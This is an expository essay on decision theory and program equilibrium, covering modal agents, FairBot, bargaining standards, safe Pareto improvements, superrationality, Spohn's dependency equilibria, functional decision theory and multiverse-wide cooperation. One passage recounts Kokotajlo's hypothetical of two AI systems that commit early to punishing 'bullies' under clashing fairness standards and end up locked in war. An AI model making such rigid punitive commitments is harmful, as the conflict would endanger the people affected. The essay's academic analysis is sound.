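In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single formula defines a modal agent, because an agent that does not cooperate defects. *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* extends the definition to any finite game. The agent has one formula for each action, and GL must prove that exactly one of them is true. The variables now stand for statements such as "player 2 takes action 3 against this agent". The rules about boxes and ranks stay the same, so each match still has exactly one outcome.

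Some games have no equilibrium between such agents. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. For any finite list of modal agents for one player, the other player has an agent that beats all of them. At each world, this agent makes the choice that would have won at the world before. Every modal agent's choice eventually stops changing, and from the next world on, this opponent wins. The opponent can stop updating beyond some high world, which keeps its formula finite. Therefore, even players who choose their agents at random are never in equilibrium.

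If the agents themselves can randomise, every finite game has an equilibrium, because each agent can play its part in an equilibrium of the ordinary game. The post also shows how agents can improve on a bad equilibrium. Each agent looks for a proof that the others will play their parts in some specified better outcome. If it finds one, it plays its own part in that outcome, and otherwise it returns to the original equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, the agents reach the better outcome. But the construction takes that outcome as given, and the agents must all use the same one.

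### Two standards of fairness

Suppose two players can divide $12, of which player 2 may receive at most $6. If they do not agree, neither gets anything. Two well-known standards of fairness recommend different splits:

- The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the players' gains. It gives each player $6.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* makes the gains proportional to the most that each player could have received, here $12 and $6. It gives player 1 $8 and player 2 $4.

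Each player submits a program that chooses "6–6", "8–4" or "walk away", and the players get the money only if both programs choose the same split. Player 1's program works like FairBot. It chooses 8–4 if PA proves that player 2's program chooses 8–4, and otherwise walks away. Player 2's program does the same with 6–6.

If both programs required the same split, they would agree by Löb's theorem, as two FairBots do. Here player 2's program never chooses 8–4, so player 1's program finds no proof that it does and walks away. Player 2's program walks away for the same reason. Both players get nothing, although either split would have been better for both.

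Making the programs willing to compromise does not help. Suppose player 1's program first looks for a proof that the other program chooses 8–4. If it finds none, it looks for a proof that the other program chooses 6–6 and accepts that split if it finds one. Player 2's program makes the same two checks in the opposite order.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's program** | 8–4 | 6–6 | Walk away |
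| **Player 2's program** | 6–6 | 8–4 | Walk away |

Every sentence counts as provable at world 0, so each program chooses the split it checks first. At world 1, each chooses the split the other checks first. From world 2 on, neither program has chosen the same split at every lower world, so neither can prove that the other will choose a particular split, and both walk away.

A compromising program fails even against one that insists on 6–6, because it concedes too late, just as WaitFairBot cooperates too late. For programs of this kind, a proof of agreement on a split requires both programs to choose that split at world 0, which they do only if both check it first. If player 1's program checked 6–6 first, both would agree on it. The programmers therefore settle the outcome when they choose the order of the checks, and each has a reason to put their own preferred split first.

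Kokotajlo uses the same two standards to show how a commitment race could end badly. He imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

### Safe Pareto improvements

If players cannot agree on which outcome is fair, they may still make disagreement less harmful. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied this for people who delegate a game to agents. By default, Levine explains, each person would tell their agent to play the original game as well as it can. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes the agents' actions and incentives so that none of the people does worse than under this default, and nobody has to predict how the agents will play.

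Suppose the cars in Chicken have a brake that works at the last moment. A driver who plans to brake late still gets 3 against an opponent who yields, and the opponent still gets 1. But two drivers who brake late have only a minor collision and get ½ each. The owners instruct their agents to choose between yielding and braking late exactly as they would have chosen between yielding and going straight, and to treat the minor collision as worth 0. Each outcome of the original game now corresponds to one at least as good for both owners, so they do not need to know how likely a crash would have been.

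The guarantee requires both owners to adopt the new instructions and both agents to play the new game as they would have played the old one. If one agent takes into account that a collision is now less harmful, it may go straight more often, and the other owner may end up worse off. Programs that read each other's code can make adoption conditional by using the late brake only if the opponent's program does the same.

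Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé have applied the idea to program games in which the players have beliefs about each other's programs and maximise expected utility. Their programs work out what would happen by default and, if both players could do better, try to renegotiate. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that will renegotiate, and can expect at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the Chicken game above, that lowest payoff is 1, compared with 0 for a crash. If 6–6 and 8–4 are the only efficient ways to divide the $12, player 1 is sure of $6 and player 2 of $4, but they can still disagree about the remaining $2.

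## Twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma: dependence between decisions or between actions

Suppose a deterministic agent that cares only about its own payoff plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Both receive the same description of the game, which tells them that the other player is a copy. They cannot contact each other or inspect each other's code. The possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Unless one of them malfunctions, they will choose alike, so each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. But neither can affect what the other does, and whatever the other does, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating.

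FairBot cooperates with its copy because its programmer programmed it to cooperate when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The twins have no such rule, so they have to decide whether the fact that they will choose alike is a reason to cooperate.

### Superrationality

Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that two rational players with the same information and payoffs will reach the same conclusion, so the two outcomes in which only one of them cooperates cannot occur. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the only other possibility, so he concluded that both should cooperate.

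The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized the argument in *Scientific American* in 1983 and called the reasoning *superrationality*. A superrational player assumes that other superrational players will reach the same answer, so looks for the answer that is best if everyone adopts it. According to LessWrong's page on the concept, Hofstadter never published a full theory. In symmetric games, his reasoning amounts to acting as if one controlled the other player's policy.

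Sometimes the best shared policy is a random one. Hofstadter offered his readers a lottery with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and each reader could submit as many entries as they liked. The readers would do best as a group if exactly one of them entered once, but they had no way to agree on who. Hofstadter (1985) calculates that if 10,000 readers take part, each should roll a die with about 6,667 faces and enter only if one particular face comes up. On average, this produces 1.5 entries, with a 22% chance that nobody enters and an expected prize of nearly $520,000.

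More than 2,000 readers wrote in, and 1,133 of them asked for a single entry. Many of those thought this made them cooperators. Others competed to name the largest number they could define, which reduced the prize to practically nothing.

In 1983 Hofstadter asked twenty friends to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that would apply against all the others. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 and leave the cooperator nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57. The logician Raymond Smullyan insisted that he would defect even against his twin or his clone, although he wavered about his mirror image.

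Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, agrees that the twins may rationally cooperate but finds the argument from symmetry too quick. If both defect, they also choose alike, so symmetry alone does not favour cooperation. The argument needs a theory of rationality from which cooperation follows, and is hard to apply to asymmetric games.

Hofstadter similarly worried that his belief in superrationality might be like the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can consistently take to be true or false. He called that sentence the Henkin sentence, but Henkin's sentence is about its own *provability*, and Löb's theorem shows that it is true. Two FairBots cooperate because of the same theorem. Nothing comparable supports superrationality, since the belief that all rational players cooperate and the belief that they all defect would each confirm itself.

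He speculated that cooperation might work like an extra axiom, and that societies which accept it survive while the others perish. Even if this is true, it does not show that a member of such a society has reason to cooperate, because a lone defector would do even better than the cooperators.

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares the logic of rational choice with the logic of truth, where self-reference leads to paradox. He proposes a principle of acyclicity that blocks paradoxical self-referring reasoning about choices, and uses it to examine the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. The twins' argument is an obvious candidate for such a principle to block, since each twin uses the result of her own deliberation as a premise in that deliberation.

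### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same. In his version, each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000. Each receives a million dollars if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand alone. A prisoner's situation then has three features:

- She can take a thousand dollars.
- She may also get a million, and nothing she does now affects whether she will.
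- She gets the million if and only if her partner does not take his thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two. In place of the third, the million depends on a prediction that she will leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that *could* have served to predict the choice. The best such process is to put a replica of the prisoner in the same predicament and see what it does. The most readily available replica is her partner, who is in the same predicament.

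The partner may be a poor replica. To see how poor, let a be the probability that he cooperates if she does, and b the probability that he defects if she does. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, her conditional expected utilities are:

- **Cooperate:** 2a
- **Defect:** b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b

EDT therefore recommends cooperation when a + b is more than 3/2. If a copy matches her choice with the same probability whether she cooperates or defects, that probability must be more than 3/4.

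In general, the threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Here defecting adds 1 and the partner's cooperation adds 2, so r is 1/2. With Lewis's dollar amounts, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 50.05%.

The condition is equivalent to a − (1 − b) > 1/2, so her partner's probability of cooperating must be more than 50 percentage points higher if she cooperates than if she doesn't. A partner who cooperates 90% of the time whatever she does gives her no reason to cooperate.

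José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that a player who is confident the other player will choose as she does no longer faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, because she has in effect ruled out two of the four outcomes. But the payoff table lists the payoffs each pair of actions would produce, however unlikely the pair is. Lewis's argument also doesn't require near-certainty.

### The dominance reply

Lewis would take the thousand in Newcomb's problem and defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the equivalence doesn't settle which choice is right. He would defect even if he were certain that his partner would choose as he does, because the partner has either cooperated or not, and defecting pays more in both cases. He adds that nobody can dismiss Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to matter, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in ordinary life.

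Ken Binmore calls the argument for cooperating the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that rational players choose alike, but thinks they do so because each has the same sufficient reason to defect. It doesn't follow that if one of them cooperated, the other would too. A player whose opponent had to copy her would be choosing between payoffs of 2 for both and 1 for both. She should choose 2, but the game would not be the Prisoner's Dilemma.

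This is convincing for two strangers who have nothing in common except being rational. It is less clear for exact copies, which cannot choose differently from each other. Both sides accept "if I cooperate, my twin cooperates" as a statement of what the evidence supports. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, says that conditionals of this kind convince one-boxers, who see a choice between a million and a thousand. Two-boxers look instead at what the choice would bring about. If both twins have defected, a causal theorist will say that had one of them cooperated, the other would still have defected, because the change would not have affected the other twin.

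Leslie (1991) takes the opposite view. He imagines a universe with two halves, in which he has an exact double. If he throws a stone, his double throws one as well, and he says he "quasi-causes" the second throw. He grants that this isn't true causation, but considers it just as good for making sure that something happens. He thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points.

### Three places where dependence can lie

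Programs that read each other's code and twins that never meet can both cooperate, but the link between the two players is different in each case.

| Situation | What depends on what | Source of the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A player submits a program | The opponent's action depends on the submitted code | The opponent reads the code |
| Two FairBots play a match | Each output depends on what PA proves about the other | A proof from both programs' code |
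| Twins play without contact | Both decisions depend on one procedure | Both players run that procedure |

When players choose which program to submit, the submitted code causes the opponent's action, so under CDT a player who expects to face FairBot should submit FairBot. A CDT player who expects mostly CooperateBots would submit DefectBot instead, but these two players differ in their beliefs about their opponents, not in their decision theory.

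Once both FairBots have each other's code, neither output has any effect on the other, but PA proves from the two programs that both cooperate. FairBot doesn't have to determine whether this proof is a reason to cooperate, because its programmer has already decided that it is.

Suppose a fault in one twin's wiring turns "cooperate" into "defect" after it has decided. The other twin's action does not change, so the two actions do not depend on each other directly. If somebody instead tampers with one twin's memory and changes its *decision*, the other twin is still unaffected. Only a change to the agent before it was copied would have altered both twins. "Their decisions depend on each other" is therefore a loose description, and a defender of cooperation has to say what the link consists of. For Spohn, it lies in the causes of the decisions, while in functional decision theory (FDT) it lies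 in the function that both twins compute.

### Spohn's dependency equilibria

Spohn starts from a joint probability distribution over pairs of actions, such as "both cooperate" or "only Ann defects". The conditional expected utility of Ann's action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probability of each of Bob's actions *given* hers. A *dependency equilibrium* is a distribution in which every action with positive probability maximises its player's conditional expected utility.

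In a Nash equilibrium, the players act independently, so Ann learns nothing about Bob's action from her own. In Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, the players can receive instructions from a shared random device, but a player who considers disobeying still assumes that the other's behaviour would stay the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting then raises a player's payoff by one, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of either kind.

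Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, but showing this takes some care. If both players are certain to cooperate, defection has probability 0, and the expected utility conditional on defecting is undefined. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions in which all four outcomes have positive probability and which comes ever closer to certain cooperation. For a small number ε, one such sequence is:

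| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² |
| **Defect** | ε² | ε |

Most of the rare defections are mutual, so a player who defects meets a cooperator with probability ε/(1 + ε). Defecting is therefore worth 1 + 2ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, this is about 1.02, while cooperating is worth nearly 2. As ε approaches 0, the distribution approaches certain mutual cooperation. The values of defecting and cooperating approach 1 and 2, so cooperation is better in the limit, as the definition requires.

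A different sequence gives the opposite result. Suppose each outcome in which only one player defects has probability ε, and mutual defection has probability ε². The distribution still approaches certain cooperation as ε shrinks, but a defector nearly always meets a cooperator and has an expected payoff of almost 3. Spohn's definition requires only that *some* sequence favours cooperation. Satisfying it therefore shows that cooperation fits a coherent belief about what a defection would indicate, but not that the players should hold this belief.

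There are also equilibria between the two extremes, one for each x from 0 to 1, in which each player cooperates with probability x. If one player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2. If one player defects, the other cooperates with probability x/2. Both actions have an expected payoff of 1 + x. The two conditional probabilities always differ by 1/2, the difference at which EDT is indifferent between the actions with these payoffs.

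The concept allows many outcomes. Spohn proves that any pair of actions is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. In a form of Chicken he considers, with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, players who receive equal amounts can each get at most 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium, 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no dependency equilibrium is better for either player than mutual cooperation. Other games have several equally defensible dependency equilibria, and Spohn leaves the choice among them to bargaining theory.

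### A decision as a common cause

Dependency equilibria appear to require a causal loop, with Ann's action influencing Bob's and Bob's influencing Ann's. Spohn dismissed them as nonsense for this reason when he first thought of them in 1982. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) removes the loop by considering what happens when a model leaves out a variable. Suppose C influences both A and B. If C is deleted from the model, A and B are still correlated, so the smaller model will contain an arrow from one to the other even though neither affects the other. An apparent influence between two actions may therefore reflect only a shared cause.

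Ordinary decision models omit the agent's state of mind when deciding, which is a cause of every action. Spohn calls a model *reflexive* if it includes this state, with the agent's beliefs, desires and resulting intention. If this state also affects things other than the action, a model that omits it will make the action seem to cause those effects.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle from 1983 has this structure. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you sick for a few hours. By noon the scan is over, so drinking seems pointless. If you foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. In Spohn's analysis, the decision comes before midnight and causes both the scan result and the drinking. The $10,000 is worth more than a few hours of sickness, so the rational decision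 is to drink. Deciding to drink includes not reopening the question at noon.

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, applies this to Newcomb's problem and contrasts two causal structures:

- **An earlier cause.** Some hidden factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. Ellery Eells proposed this structure in 1982. He argued that an agent who knows her own state of mind gets no further evidence about the prediction from her action, so she should take both boxes.
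- **The decision itself as the cause.** The agent's decision influences both the prediction and her later action. She should then decide to take one box, and causal reasoning alone is enough to show it.

Smoking is a parallel case. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, abstaining does not lower the risk of cancer. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, it would be rational not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

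For the second structure to fit Newcomb's problem, the decision has to come before the prediction, but the agent may not hear about the boxes until afterwards. Spohn answers that a rational agent was committed to one box all along and discovers this when she thinks about it, just as people believe that no polar bears live in Africa without having considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. A causal theorist will also object that the agent can still reconsider in front of the boxes, and would gain $1,000 by doing so. Spohn replies that she can reconsider but shouldn't, because an early decision has a higher expected utility than a late one.

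The same paper extends the idea to two players whose decisions are "entangled", meaning that they influence each other while the players form their intentions. It allows this even for players who never communicate. The opponent objects that a player could break the entanglement and defect, which Spohn calls the hardest question of all. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who breaks her commitment loses the million, whereas here she seems to harm only her partner. Spohn answers that one *may* represent the players as jointly committed, but he does not insist that cooperation is the only rational choice.

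The decisions of exact copies have a common cause, the agent they were copied from. If each twin makes up its mind after the copying, the original agent influences both decisions, but neither decision influences the other. This is Eells's structure, in which Spohn's own reasoning favours taking both boxes and, by analogy, defecting. If the original agent had already committed itself to cooperating with copies, that commitment causes both actions, and Spohn's defence of one-boxing likewise supports cooperation. Within causal decision theory, then, whether the twins should cooperate depends on whether the decision came before or after the copying.

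Other proposals change a different part of the causal model. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, adds non-causal knowledge to the causal network and also concludes that the agent should take one box. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, keeps causal dependence but applies it to policies instead of single actions, because predictors and simulations respond to how an agent *would* act. Barnett describes the whole dispute as being about what an agent should hold fixed while comparing its options.

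### One function in two places

Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, adds a new kind of node to the causal graph to represent the output of an abstract computation. Arrows lead from this node to every physical system that carries out the computation. FDT uses the same idea. To evaluate an option, the agent supposes that its decision function outputs that option, then follows the arrows.

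For exact copies, both actions depend on the same node. If the function returns "cooperate", each twin gets 2, and if it returns "defect", each gets 1. The agent never considers an outcome in which only one of them cooperates, so the dominance argument, which holds the other twin's action fixed, does not apply.

This graph has the same shape as one with a common cause, but the node represents the output of a function rather than an event. That output doesn't occur at a particular time, so it doesn't matter whether the twins decided before or after the copying. Agents with no shared origin, such as two built independently on different planets, would be linked in the same way if they computed the same function, as two calculators are when they add the same numbers.

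If the agent is unsure about its opponent, FDT gives a threshold that agrees with Lewis's. Let s be the probability that the opponent runs the same function. Otherwise the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability c. The agent's options are worth:

- **Cooperate:** 2s + 2c(1 − s)
- **Defect:** s + (1 + 2c)(1 − s)

Cooperating is better by 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates when s is more than 1/2. If all other opponents choose at random with equal odds, s is more than 1/2 when the two players' actions match in more than 3/4 of cases.

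EDT and FDT recommend different actions when a correlation comes from something other than a shared decision function. Suppose a matchmaker secretly pairs strangers by a gene that inclines people to cooperate, and partners choose alike 80% of the time. EDT treats a player's choice as evidence about the gene, and therefore about her partner, so it recommends cooperation. Eells argued that if she already knows her own inclinations, her choice may add no evidence. FDT treats the gene like the lesion in the smoking puzzle. Her partner isn't running her decision function, so FDT recommends defection.

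### When do two processes compute the same function?

FDT therefore has to distinguish processes that compute the agent's function from processes that are merely correlated with its choices. William MacAskill argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is often no fact about which of these a process is doing. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign marks positive numbers in that country, but different functions if it means what it means to us. The physical processes are the same under both interpretations.

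A defender of FDT can reply that the test should be whether one output can be inferred from the other, rather than whether the two are the same. The two displays pass this test under either interpretation, for anyone who knows how they are related. Nesov's proof-based agent already uses a similar criterion, since it takes one box if it can prove that the predictor's program gives the same output as its own. A proof that the outputs are opposite would link the two programs equally well. This reply answers the example for programs with known code. People have no source code from which to prove anything, so the defender still has to say which regularities count in their case.

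MacAskill also objected that FDT's recommendations change discontinuously. In his example, a predictor goes only by people's nationality, which happens to be a good guide to whether they take one box. FDT recommends taking two boxes, because nobody is modelling the agent's reasoning. If the predictor's method is then changed bit by bit into a detailed simulation, FDT switches to one box at some point, although each step is trivial. A natural reply is that the probability s can rise gradually, and that any theory which compares two options will switch abruptly when one overtakes the other. This reply works only if "a 30% chance that the predictor computes my function" still means something when all the physical facts are known, and it doesn't if MacAskill is right that those facts leave the question open.

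In 2018 Wolfgang Schwarz described a case in which this kind of link connects a man's decision to one his father made before he was born. The man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory (FDT). If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. A supporter can answer that following this recommendation makes people like him exist, but Schwarz considers it plainly wrong for someone who already exists and whose choice cannot change that.

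### If the function had another output

Suppose the twins' program defects. FDT still has to evaluate "if this program returned 'cooperate', both twins would get 2", but the condition is mathematically impossible for a deterministic program with fixed input. The other twin's output would presumably be different too, but it isn't obvious whether the same is true of a program that differs from the twins' by one line, or of a theorem that somebody proved by running the program.

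One reply is that CDT has a similar problem, because to consider an action that a deterministic agent will not take, a causal theorist has to suppose that the action does not follow from its causes. But theorists have worked out rules for cutting an action off from its causes in a graph, and they have no rules for deciding which parts of mathematics to revise.

Proof is a partial substitute. The proof-based agent described earlier cooperates with its copy because it can prove what follows from each of its outputs, but such proofs can mislead an agent in other cases, such as the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

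One could also suppose something possible, such as that the designers had written a different program. Both twins would then have run that program, by ordinary causation. This avoids the impossible supposition, but it changes the question to which program the designers should have written. Causal theorists can answer that question without changing their view of what each twin should do.

### Cooperation with agents nobody can inspect

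Oesterheld asked in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) whether superrational cooperation could extend to agents so far away that no signal will ever pass between us. These agents may have quite different values, with some caring mostly about preventing suffering and others about knowledge or beauty. Each might be able to advance the others' aims with little effort. If they all did so, each set of values would be better served than if everyone pursued only their own.

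FairBot would have no code to examine here. Several assumptions have to take the place of its proof:

- The universe (or multiverse) is large enough to contain many agents who face this question.
- Some of them reason about it in a way similar enough to ours that our decision is evidence about theirs.
- Rational agents should take such evidence into account, as EDT does, or should count the agents as running the same decision function. CDT gives no reason to cooperate.
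- The agents care about what happens in places they cannot affect, and can estimate one another's values well enough to benefit them.

Spohn's account gives little support here, because agents in regions that have never interacted may have no relevant common cause, and certainly none that is an earlier decision by one of them. The dependence would have to be evidential or come from a shared function. Leslie's double in the other half of the universe is the extreme case, in which the two agents are identical. Oesterheld's proposal relies on much looser similarities.

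With so many participants, it might seem that even a tiny correlation would be enough. A simple model with the payoffs used so far shows when that is true. Suppose there are two sets of values, with n agents holding each. An agent cooperates by giving up 1 unit of what it values to produce 2 units of what the other group values. Let Δ be the amount by which an agent's cooperation raises the probability that each member of the other group cooperates, and let δ be the corresponding amount for the other members of its own group. In expectation, cooperation then brings 2nΔ units of what the agent values. It costs 1 unit directly and (n − 1)δ more because the agent's own group also gives up more. An evidential agent cooperates if

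2nΔ > 1 + (n − 1)δ.

When n is 1, this is the earlier condition that Δ be more than 1/2. When n is a million and δ is 0, Δ only has to be more than one in two million. If δ is 1%, it has to be more than about 0.5%. In a very large population, the strength of the correlation hardly matters by itself, but agents with different values must be at least half as strongly correlated with us as agents who share our values. People with the same values probably also reason more alike, so this condition may not hold.

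Hofstadter's experiments suggest that we should be cautious in assuming people reason alike. His friends all faced the same dilemma, yet they split fourteen to six. This split does not measure Δ, because the people who found the argument for cooperating persuasive may still have been strongly correlated with one another. But it suggests that the relevant group is much smaller than the set of all intelligent agents, and perhaps limited to those who have thought about superrationality and take it seriously.

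The participants would also have to agree, without negotiating, on how much weight to give each set of values. Two programs with different standards of fairness failed to divide $12 even though each could read the other's code. Distant agents have even less information about each other and, unlike FairBot, cannot make their cooperation conditional on what a particular partner actually does.

Eells's argument about self-knowledge raises another problem. A person usually knows which way she is leaning before she makes the final decision, and she may already have used this as evidence about what similar agents will do. She then learns little more from the decision itself. An exact copy shares every step of her deliberation, including the last, so for twins the final step is still evidence about what the other will do. A distant stranger who resembles her only in general outlook may share the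 leaning but not the final step, and cooperation is worthwhile only if that step still provides enough evidence to satisfy the inequality above.
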